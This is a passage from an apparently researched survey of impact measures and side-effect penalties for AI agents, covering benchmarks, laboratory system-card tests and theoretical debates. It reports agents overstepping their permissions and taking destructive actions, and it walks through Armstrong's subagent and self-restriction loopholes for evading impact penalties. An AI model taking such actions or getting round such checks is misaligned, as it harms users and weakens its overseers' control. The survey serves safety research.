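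These figures come from agents tested on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. When Turner and colleagues repeated the first task with other levels and the same settings, AUP caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, so the 28 per cent in the table probably reflects a favourable set of levels. Side effects also tended to increase when agents trained on more levels. The experiment shows that AUP can work without a list of states, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task and the levels.

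### What counts as a side effect of a tool call

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which can edit a file, send a message, make a payment or delete a record. A no-op is easy to define, since the agent can just not make the call. It is harder to measure how the effects of making the call differ from those of the no-op. An inbox has no list of possible states, the agent cannot simulate how colleagues will answer an email, and it cannot learn auxiliary Q-values by experimenting on a real bank account for a million steps.

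The damage is also varied. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classified 207 reported incidents and exploits. Agents wrote to or overwrote files in 44 per cent of them, deleted data in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. The harm extended beyond the agent's project in 42 per cent of the reports. Even reading can close off options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on "trap reads", in which reading an item rules out a change the agent will need to make later, and notes that other recent tests treat an unnecessary read as a wasted call at worst.

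A definition of side effects that fits tool calls comes from insurance. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) starts from a contract that lists the external things at stake, such as ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action has a side effect if, compared with a null action, it changes the probabilities of what happens next to at least one listed item, and the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change by itself. The agent's private reasoning does not count as a side effect.

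To price such an action, Chen compares it with a "safe default" that serves the same intention and commits the user to less. For sending an email, the default is saving a draft. For paying an invoice, it is preparing the payment for approval. The contract fixes these pairs in advance, so the operator cannot later choose a default that makes the action look cheap. The price, or toll, is

toll(a) = ρ(loss after action a) − ρ(loss after the safe default)

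where ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number and the agent behaves the same way afterwards in both cases. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. Chen's standard choice for ρ gives additional weight to large losses:

ρ(L) = (1/θ) · log E[exp(θL)]

Suppose sending a payment has a 2 per cent chance of losing $5,000 to a fraudster, while saving it as a draft loses nothing. The average loss from sending it is $100. With θ = 0.001 per dollar, the toll is 1,000 × log(0.98 + 0.02 × e⁵), or about $1,373. An agent with a risk budget of $3,000 could send two such payments. It would have to save the third as a draft or ask a human.

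Chen proves that the total toll of the executed actions stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ if the estimated tolls are all high enough with that same probability. Another theorem shows that if the toll depends only on a running total of exposure, splitting one large payment into ten small ones does not change the total toll. The paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

The toll is an impact measure as defined here, since it scores the difference between an action and a baseline. Chen uses it to block actions instead of subtracting it from a reward. The safe default avoids some of the problems with no-ops, because a person chooses a sensible alternative for each kind of action. But the contract must list everything worth protecting, because damage to anything else adds nothing to the toll.

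### Training agents on what their tools do

Most work on side effects in language-model agents relies on rules and examples. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld in which each of 18 tools carries a label for its effect. Each label implies a rule:

| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of next Friday | Skip it if the answer is already known |
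| Read | List emails | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a calendar event | Read the current entry first |
| Destructive | Send an email, delete an event | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone once the recipients have read it. A program checks the runs, so no human or language model has to judge the result. It replays each agent's calls and uses the labels to check them against the rules. It also fails any run that changes something outside the task.

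Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on about 6,000 correct examples from this office, mixed with 15,000 public examples of tool use. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters made 94 deletions, sends and similar calls without confirmation across 498 test tasks, and changed unrelated items in a tenth of the tasks. The first trained version broke no rules on the same test and succeeded 99 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent before training.

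The caution did not carry over to new tools. In a simulated online shop with 17 tools new to the model, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. The first two trained versions made 37 and 24, even though they completed more tasks overall. When a user asked to buy something, the trained models often paid without asking. They had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. The model could not see the effect labels by default. Adding them to the tool descriptions lowered the count only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

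Training on examples of mistakes did not solve this. Compared with further training on correct examples alone, one such method cut unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop from 24 to 5, but it also lowered task success there by 16.6 percentage points. None of the three methods tested raised success on unfamiliar tasks. The drop in both destructive calls and task success resembles the effect of an impact penalty with too large a weight, but the model learned which calls to make and avoid, and nothing in its training scored how much a call changed the world.

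Some training methods subtract a penalty from a reward. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for the outcome and penalises steps that break checkable rules, such as "read before you mutate". On simple system-administration and customer-service tasks, this made almost every run free of violations while success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, although the small model rarely completed those tasks with or without it. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the reward comes from a judge that sees every tool call, so the agent can lose reward for an unsafe step even if its final answer looks fine. Like an impact penalty, these penalties lower the reward, but they depend on a written rule or a judge's opinion instead of a measured difference from a baseline.

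### Penalising favours that harm absent teams

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied the side effects of one agent helping another. In their benchmark, FavorBench, two agents work in a shared code repository, and each may edit only its own files. An agent that needs a change elsewhere must ask a reviewer. The reviewer then becomes unavailable, but the other agent can make the change as a favour. In "trap" tasks, the obvious version of the change breaks an absent team's service, but a safe version always exists.

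A favour counts as harmful if the absent team's tests fail and undoing the favour repairs them. Choudhury and colleagues ran 200 trap tasks under each of four conditions, all with the model GPT-6 Luna. They added a penalty for harm in one condition. In two others, the agents instead received feedback after errors, either a list of recently edited files or the exact code responsible. The numbers of favours below follow from the reported percentages:

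| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback listing edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback naming the code responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty lowered the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the requesting agents' task completion rate fell by the same amount. But the number of harmless favours rose, so the agents had also switched to safer versions of the change. Precise feedback led to about as many harmful favours as the penalty did, and far more harmless ones. It gave the agents the information they needed to find the safe version, whereas a penalty mainly gives them a reason to look for it.

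This is a penalty on one known harm, and it works only because someone had written tests for the absent team's service. The test for harm does use a baseline, since it compares the outcome with what would happen without the favour. A plain rule had an even stronger effect. In a separate run that mixed trap tasks with harmless ones, agents told to edit only what their own task required stopped doing favours entirely, including harmless ones. Results also varied by model. In the main experiments, between 0 and 1.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on trap tasks were harmful, compared with up to 75.2 per cent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

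### What agents will pay to avoid harm

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models give up to avoid a side effect when no impact penalty applies. Nine models each drove a pair of tractors through 30 simulated corn harvests. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually took 2 units of fuel. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

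Rocks served as a check that the models understood the game. Hitting one cost 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor, and every model avoided at least 99 per cent of them. How the models treated animals depended on the instructions. In one version, Brazilek and colleagues told the models that their score included whether they behaved as a moral agent, without defining this. Five of the six reasoning models tested under both versions then drove over at most 5.4 per cent of the animals they met. The sixth's rate was 38.7 per cent. When the researchers removed this criterion, all six drove over at least 84 per cent.

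The moral instruction was also easy to weaken. The share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over rose from about 3 per cent to 18 per cent when the prompt included four lines about how the tractor works. The share also rose with the fuel needed to go round the animals, from 17 per cent at 1 unit to 38.7 per cent at 8. But when the instructions included the treatment of animals in the score, the share fell below 1 per cent in both models tested.

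HarvestBench is a test and contains no impact measure, but its results support the original case for one. The models responded reliably to stated penalties, such as damage from rocks, but unreliably to harms that nobody had mentioned. The tested models are older than today's best models, and a game with an explicit trade-off for each choice is simpler than most real work.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) uses 365 tasks to test whether agents ruin correct work by trying to fix it after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. They ruined work they had just finished more often than work supported by saved evidence.

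### Recovering after harm

A penalty applied at the moment of action does little to guide an agent once the damage is done. With the stepwise inaction baseline, for example, the agent that left the front door open has no reason to go back and close it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats recovery from harm as a separate task with its own reward. An agent starts in a harmful state, such as a computer infected by a fake update, and must reach a safe one in a way people approve of.

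The team collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans from people who rated each plan on eight qualities, including whether it would cause new harm. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to choose among plans that an agent proposed. On BackBench, their set of 50 recovery tasks, human raters placed the resulting recoveries 120 Elo points above the basic agent's, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three.

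The method assumes that something else has already detected the harm. People agreed only weakly on which plan was better, with an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The method does not use a baseline state to define success. This avoids unwanted offsetting but makes the agent depend on learned human preferences, which impact measures were meant to do without.

### What the laboratories test

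AI companies now test their models for destructive actions before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model, has sections on avoiding accidentally destroying data and on asking users for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as those causing unauthorised transactions or data loss. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

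In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that passing such tests does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. It also monitors all of Astra's tool use in its products for misaligned behaviour.

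Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two tests of destructive behaviour, one in an artificial computer system and the other starting from transcripts of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to *Claude Code*, an online summary of the results, the testers selected transcripts that contained a destructive action, had a model choose again from that point, and used another language model to judge the choice. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often than the older Claude Opus 4.6. In its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, so better forecasts of their consequences would not be enough to prevent them.

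All these tests count actions that a judge or rule classifies as destructive or out of bounds. They are not impact measures in the technical sense, because they don't score the size of a change against a baseline.

No laboratory is publicly known to have trained a frontier model with AUP or a similar penalty. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to changes ranging from its pre-training data to how its behaviour was graded during reinforcement learning, and its summary of those changes does not mention an impact measure. Companies do not publish their full reward functions, so this is weak evidence that none of them has tried one. The closest published method for language-model agents is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which keeps the structure of AUP but replaces its Q-values with scores from any suitable function.

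## Loopholes in impact measures and the dispute over values

AUP scores an action by how much it changes what the agent itself could achieve. A capable agent could get round this by building a helper and letting the helper gain power instead. Armstrong described this problem in a series of posts in 2020, calling such helpers subagents.

### How a helper escapes the penalty

His post *Appendix*, on how a subagent could get powerful, gives a small example. A robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the wall contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the penalty uses one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. If the nearest glowing square is k moves away, the robot needs k moves and one teleport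 to reach the button, so the auxiliary goal is worth γ^(k+1).

The robot starts two moves from a glowing square. With γ = 0.9, the auxiliary goal has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving one step closer raises the value to 0.81, so the penalty for that step is 0.081 times the weight. If the weight is high, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a glowing square, and presses the blue button without gaining any power.

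Now suppose there are spare parts near the start:

1. The robot builds a helper while staying two moves from a glowing square. Its best plan for the red button is still to walk to the square itself, so the auxiliary goal stays at 0.729 and there is no penalty.
2. It programs the helper so that the helper would neither speed up nor slow down that plan.
3. It switches the helper on and takes only no-ops from then on. The stepwise inaction baseline now compares a no-op with a no-op, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.
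4. The helper steps on the glowing square and teleports to the blue button.

If the robot itself has to be on the button, the helper can disable the robot and carry it there. Building the helper is worthwhile when it takes at least three fewer turns than walking to the button.

The helper's program can be very short. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives one that tells the helper to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever its builder wants. The penalty depends on how well the robot would do if it began pursuing the auxiliary goal now. The helper has to keep that hypothetical result constant, but can act freely once the robot is clearly doing something else.

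### Which baselines and measures fail

Rollouts close part of this loophole. If the agent simulates a long series of no-ops and then actually takes only no-ops, the helper can't tell the simulation from reality, so it has to keep the agent's abilities level in both. Armstrong argues that the comparison then works like a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the helper came into existence.

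That baseline is only slightly harder to escape. In another of his grid worlds, the agent starts eight moves from a red button, and the penalty applies if it comes any closer. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking a winding route of 28 turns to its goal. A helper can take the short route past the button in nine turns. This doesn't raise the agent's measured ability, because the helper would ignore an order to press the button. With γ = 0.9, the reward is worth 0.05 by the long route and 0.39 by the short one, before counting the time it takes to build the helper.

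The helper still can't press the red button. If it were about to, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the agent's measured ability would rise. The penalty therefore stops the helper from changing the measured outcome, but no longer stops it from gaining the power to do so.

Penalties on lost abilities hold up better. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button, so it pays the penalty. Armstrong's results come out as follows:

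| What the penalty covers | Stepwise inaction | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Helper escapes | Penalty still works |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities, as in relative reachability | Helper escapes | Penalty still works |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities, as in AUP | Helper escapes | Helper mostly escapes |

Adding the helper's abilities to the penalty would require defining what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling towards the goal would serve as well as a robot, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it chose to act differently. Penalising any rise in anyone's abilities would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

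The agent can also avoid the penalty without a helper. A robot that permanently disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button, because it can no longer turn towards the button. In general, a penalty on what the agent could do later fails if the agent can restrict its own later actions.

Armstrong worked these cases out by hand, and they don't show that a trained agent would find such a plan. A penalty with many auxiliary goals also constrains the helper much more, but the helper only has to reduce the penalty. The successful tests of AUP don't show that it avoids this problem, because the agents in those small worlds could not program anything.

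### Penalising the agent's own gain in power

In his response, Turner first asked why an agent would cause a catastrophe at all. His catastrophic convergence conjecture (2020) holds that the best policies for misaligned goals tend to be catastrophic because gaining power helps the agent achieve those goals. He argued that people can still achieve most of what they want as long as they keep control of the future, and that an agent has a reason to take that control only to serve its own goal, unless its goal is to hurt people. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war.

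If the conjecture is true, an agent with no reason to gain power has little reason to cause a catastrophe. Turner therefore proposed penalising gains in power instead of all changes in ability. An agent that makes paperclips could improve its production a little, but would lose reward for building many factories or copying itself.

The ability to stay switched on is a natural proxy for power, but it has the same loophole. The agent could build a machine that limits it whenever it tries to survive for survival's sake. Its measured ability to survive would then stay level while its real power grew. Turner therefore dropped the auxiliary goals and measured the agent's ability to earn its own task reward, since an agent that suppresses this ability also gives up its reason for wanting power. His final version of the penalty is

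λ · max(E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the most task reward the agent could collect from a state. Here s_a is the state after the action, and s_∅ is the state after a no-op. The numerator leaves out reward earned at the current step, so the agent can collect that reward without penalty as long as the reward it could collect later doesn't increase. The denominator is what the agent loses by waiting one step.

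Suppose γ is 0.99, no action earns an immediate reward, and a no-op leads to a state worth 100. If the best action leads to a state worth 101, waiting loses 0.99 and the penalty for that action is λ/0.99, or about 1.01λ. An action that leads to a state worth 100.2 has a penalty of about 0.20λ. Dividing by the loss from waiting keeps the penalty for the best action high even though that action improves the agent's prospects by only 1 per cent. In the off-switch test, this agent left the switch alone once λ exceeded 0.125.

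Armstrong found a way round this version too. The agent designs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the work finishes on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Continuing and pausing then have the same expected reward at each stage, so the penalty is zero. Turner largely agreed that the underlying problem is an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions.

Krakovna objected that a penalty on how much task reward the agent could attain would make it either do nothing or pursue the reward as before, depending on λ. The penalty also does not cover ordinary side effects. Suppose an AI earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks would make it better at its task, so it would be penalised for reading them. It would not be penalised for letting a virus escape and causing a pandemic, because this would not increase its power. Turner replied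 that he had designed this version for superintelligent agents, and agreed that it was unsuitable for worlds like SafeLife.

The conjecture also assumes that misaligned agents would seek a great deal of power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual arguments don't establish this. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent might find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity for it. Thorstad finds the same gap in Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems on power-seeking. Turner has noted that the theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds the agent can fully observe.

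Thorstad adds that language models understand morality well enough not to take a badly specified goal literally. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, the model refused. A refusal in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent would behave, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions while aware that they were transgressive. But Thorstad is right on his main point, that nobody has shown that most misaligned goals lead to catastrophic power-seeking.

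Turner did not present the conjecture as settled. At the end of his 2020 series of posts, he published these credences:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| A simple formula exists that avoids catastrophe | 25% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal works better than using other goals | 65% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents below human level | 65% |
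| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally produces agents that try to take over the world | 75% |
| The idea of AUP, correctly implemented, prevents catastrophe if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| Changes in attainable utility describe how people feel affected by events | 95% |

The conjecture and the claim that depends on it have about a 60 per cent chance of both being true (0.70 × 0.85). That estimate is for the idea itself, and Turner was much less confident that anyone could reduce it to a simple formula.

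He later added a warning to these posts that they treat a reward function as the agent's goal, which he now considers a serious misconception. He thinks reward instead strengthens or weakens whatever computations produced the agent's behaviour during training. An agent trained with an impact penalty may therefore learn cautious habits without trying to minimise the penalty. This weakens both the argument that the penalty would restrain a capable agent and Armstrong's argument, in which the agent searches for the easiest way round the penalty.

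### Can a measure of impact be neutral about values?

Rohin Shah, who was first author on *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, raised a more general objection when discussing Turner's early proposals. He argued that an impact measure must either depend on human values, miss some catastrophe, or stop the AI from doing anything useful.

A large enough penalty on every action except the no-op prevents all harm without any reference to values, but it makes the agent useless because the agent never acts. Shah argued that a measure that is both useful and value-neutral would miss some harms. As an example, he imagined that people cared deeply about never losing at Go to a machine. Building AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players, would then have been a catastrophe, although it changed very little in the physical world.

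Lindner and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which an AI runs a chemical plant and the penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases ten tonnes of oxygen, and another, equally productive, releases one tonne of poison. At any positive λ, the AI will choose the poison, unless λ is so high that it shuts the plant down. A neutral penalty can also discourage improvements, such as a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Lindner and colleagues also list unsafe baselines, offsetting, delayed effects and the choice of λ as challenges.

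Lindner and colleagues share Arbital's worry that an agent with better forecasts will be penalised for almost everything it does. Making the agent's perception coarser is also risky. Krakovna has pointed out that an agent that can't distinguish arrangements of air molecules may also fail to notice poisonous gas.

Turner replied by asking for an example of a terrible outcome that an objective measure would rate as low impact, and said he had yet to see one. He later argued that although people's values may be fragile, their ability to achieve them is not. In his view, most real catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike, would damage the prospects of almost any agent, and values like the one about Go are too strange to matter much.

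This is a fair answer to the Go example, but it doesn't cover harm that affects only people. Turner himself considered a trauma that would leave people unable to pursue their goals but wouldn't affect AIs or trout. He took this to show that human psychology is fragile. People's power would fall, as he noted, but AUP measures the agent's power, which would not change. The escaped virus poses a similar problem for his revised penalty.

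Krakovna's position is easier to defend. She accepts that a useful measure probably needs some information about values, and asks only that the measure be easier to design than a full account of what people want. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of things people care about, or infer what matters from the present state of the room. Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent could ask a person for feedback when its impact score is high. These proposals all give up strict neutrality without requiring a complete list of values.

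### Whose abilities the agent preserves

Information about people's values still has to come from someone, and people in the same place may want different things. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander when an AI assistant helps a single user. They generated 5 × 5 grid worlds in which boxes can block people's way, and measured how strongly the bystander's actions over three steps influenced the resulting state. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if this influence, added up over an episode, was lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

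The team trained assistants either to maximise the user's influence over the future or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's influence | Helps with inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
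| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The effect depended on the assistant's objective as well as its power. Assistants that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. In other layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or left in place a box that trapped the bystander in a corner.

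The random assistant is a questionable baseline because it sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident. Against that baseline, leaving the box in place counts as harm, whereas a comparison with inaction would count it as no impact. None of the assistants had an impact penalty, so the experiment doesn't test AUP. But it shows why preserving the agent's own abilities may not be enough. An assistant standing on someone else's goal can still move freely.

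Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. Across 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. Designers would have to decide how much weight each person gets, and the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

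### Small changes that add up

Some losses come from many actions that are each nearly harmless. Yang and colleagues describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. One booking hardly matters, but repeated bookings make it harder for everyone else to organise their work.

AUP can miss this kind of decline because it scales each penalty by what the agent can attain at that moment. Suppose each action lowers every auxiliary value by 1 per cent and earns 0.01 in task reward. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.0067, so the action is worth taking. The divisor, SCALE, falls with the values, so the next action has the same penalty. After 100 actions the agent has 37 per cent of its original attainable utility, and after 500 it has less than 1 per cent. Comparing against a baseline of inaction since the start would count the whole loss, but it would also bring back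 the incentive for offsetting.

Turner dealt with a related flaw in his 2018 proposal. Suppose each press of a button has a penalty of 0.1 and the agent hopes to gain 0.5 from pressing it. The agent would never plan more than five presses at a time. But if it counted only future penalties and those presses failed, it would plan five more, and could go on indefinitely. Turner's solution was to carry past penalties forward within a long period, such as 100 years.

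A running total for one agent doesn't limit what many agents do together. Turner hoped that the combined effect of several low-impact agents would be no more than the sum of their budgets. That sum could still be large with a million agents, and his conjecture explicitly excludes risks from the wide use of similar systems. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers gradual change the more likely danger. He expects AI to make the world faster and more complicated until people can no longer steer it, and he doubts that these outcomes involve more "objective impact" than the help people wanted.

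### Overhead and competition

Turner also listed practical reasons for pessimism. An impact penalty takes time to implement and computing power to run, and training takes longer if designers begin with a very cautious agent and relax the penalty slowly. His revised version needs less computing power because the agent has to predict only its own task reward. Competition would still tempt developers to relax the penalty too far or leave it out, and if the technology for powerful AI were widely available, one developer who did so could cause the catastrophe that everyone else had avoided. Low-impact agents could do little to stop this. Turner acknowledges that preventing others from building dangerous AI probably takes more power than AUP would allow.

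## Setting the strength of the penalty

If the weight on an impact penalty is too small, the penalty doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent never acts. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious way to find a value in between. Designers start with a weight μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it gradually until the agent takes some action that raises its task score.

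Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is safe. Nobody knows even roughly what the right value is, so nobody knows how far to lower the weight at each step. The AI could do nothing for a million steps, and the next step could skip the useful range and make it dangerous. There may also be no useful range. If the AI does anything at all, people may report and comment on it, which could affect economic policy or the later development of AI. An AI that foresees these effects receives a large penalty for every action, so a weight low enough to let it act might also let it do great harm.

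Lindner and colleagues suggest that this second problem depends on which actions have large effects. Typical actions, such as moving, are part of almost every task, unlike atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If typical actions disturb the world in unpredictable ways, designers have to choose between an idle agent and one with too weak a penalty. If only atypical actions do, the penalty can block them without hindering ordinary work.

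Raising λ during training, as in the SafeLife experiments, is the opposite approach. That works in a simulation, where early damage does no real harm, but a deployed agent would do its damage before the penalty became strong enough to stop it.

### Choosing the weight from four numbers

Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, argued that designers who know four numbers can choose a weight that gives a reasonable plan on the first try. He compares whole plans. Each has a utility u between 0 and 1, which is the task reward it earns over time, and an impact I, which is its total penalty before weighting. The agent picks the plan with the highest u − λI. (The post writes 1/R for λ.)

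As λ falls, plans with more utility and more impact become worthwhile. A plan with utility u′ and impact I′ overtakes a more modest one when

λ < (u′ − u) / (I′ − I)

TurnTrout illustrates this with two jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. The round pays $11.25 an hour on average, but it adds only $25 for three more hours than mowing. Someone should therefore choose it only if they value their time at less than $8.33 an hour. Similarly, once the agent has a good plan, it would switch to a catastrophic one only if the little utility still missing made up for all the additional impact.

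The four numbers are:

- I_sat, the most impact that any reasonable plan has
- I_cat, the least impact that any catastrophic plan has
- u_low, the lowest utility the designers would accept
- u_high, the utility of the best reasonable plan

Once λ is below (u_high − u_low) / I_sat, the agent prefers the best reasonable plan to anything with utility below u_low. A catastrophe can become the best choice only once λ is below (1 − u_low) / (I_cat − I_sat).

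In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, whose utility ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. If the reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, the first limit is 0.3/1 = 0.3 and the second is 0.6/9 = 0.067. Any weight between the two is safe and useful, and the upper limit is 4.5 times the lower one. (The post gives the size of this buffer as 4.5, but by its own definition, which subtracts 1 from the ratio, it is 3.5.)

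The table shows u − λI for four invented plans that fit these numbers:

| λ | Do nothing (u = 0, I = 0) | Modest plan (u = 0.4, I = 0.2) | Good plan (u = 0.7, I = 1) | Catastrophe (u = 1, I = 10) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −2.3 | −29 | Do nothing |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −9 | Modest plan |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.5 | −1 | Good plan |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.8 | Catastrophe |

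This also shows why halving the penalty's weight works better than subtracting a fixed amount. Designers who start at 1,000 and subtract 0.5 at each step reach 0.5 after 1,999 steps, and the next step takes the weight to 0, which removes the penalty. If they halve the weight each time, they reach 0.244 after 12 steps. They cannot skip the safe range, because it spans a factor of 4.5 and each step changes the weight only by a factor of 2.

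They still need a safe starting weight. If the measure uses units in which reasonable plans have an impact of 0.001 and catastrophes 0.01, the safe weights lie between 67 and 300, so starting at 1 is dangerous. TurnTrout suggests using the impact of making one paperclip as the unit.

In the comments, Donald Hobson objected that a plan with enormous impact could still win if its utility was high enough, and that a hard limit on impact would be safer. Turner replied that utility cannot exceed 1. A hard limit would give a wider margin in Turner's example, since any limit between 1 and 10 allows the best reasonable plan and rules out every catastrophe. Turner said there were good theoretical reasons to avoid hard limits, but did not give them there.

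The theorem is correct, but it relies on an impact measure that already separates catastrophes from reasonable plans. If catastrophes had only three times the impact of reasonable plans, the two limits in the example would both be 0.3, leaving no guaranteed range. Armstrong's helper robots are a worse case, because they let an agent gain power with almost no measured impact. Turner acknowledges that designers would have to estimate the ratio informally, but argues that they would at least be thinking about the right quantity.

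In Turner's later model of delayed correction, the weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the correction comes at any given step. Designers who know only that the correction will take n steps on average can set p = 1/n, which Turner and colleagues justify as the choice that assumes the least beyond that average. The weight is then 1/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for a correction expected after 100 steps. Designers who set the weight this way are not aiming for any particular rate of accidents.

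### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Designers can also let the weight change while the agent works. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that makes a system more cautious after bad outcomes and less cautious after good ones. The name comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will contain the true outcome. A robot that plans around such sets has to allow for every pedestrian's possible movements, even those of people nowhere near its path. The controller avoids this by regulating the robot's decisions directly.

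Lekeufack and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that crosses a busy area in drone footage of real pedestrians. The robot's planner weighs progress towards its goal against distance from people, and λ is the weight on distance. The controller adjusts λ to keep the robot at least two metres from the nearest person on average. The robot crossed faster than one that used prediction sets. But when the researchers made the adjustments very small, λ rose too slowly and the robot collided with people.

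The method's guarantee requires the system to be eventually safe. This means there is a level of caution λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. The definition allows K steps because a robot may not be able to get out of someone's way in one. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the pedestrians behave, and holds even if they try to make the robot fail.

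Lekeufack and colleagues also give a version that chooses a fixed setting from n trials before deployment. Designers pick the least cautious setting whose average loss in the trials is at most

ε − (1 − ε)/n

where ε is the target. The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε. With a target of 5 per cent and 100 trials, the limit is 0.0405, so the chosen setting may fail in at most four trials. With fewer than 19 trials the limit is negative and no setting qualifies. This version assumes that the new case resembles the trials and that more caution never increases the loss. It also requires designers to work out what would have happened in each trial under every other setting, which usually takes a simulator.

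### Calibrated Collective Oversight

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati combined this controller with a penalty based on AUP in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They call the method Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO) and intend it for agents that are more capable than their supervisors. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of them is always a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or handing over to a person.
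2. A group of overseers gives every action a score q. The overseers can be smaller language models, simple rules or the Q-functions that AUP uses.
3. The penalty for an action is the total distance between its scores and those of the baseline: Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.
4. The system carries out the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), and chooses the baseline if there is a tie.
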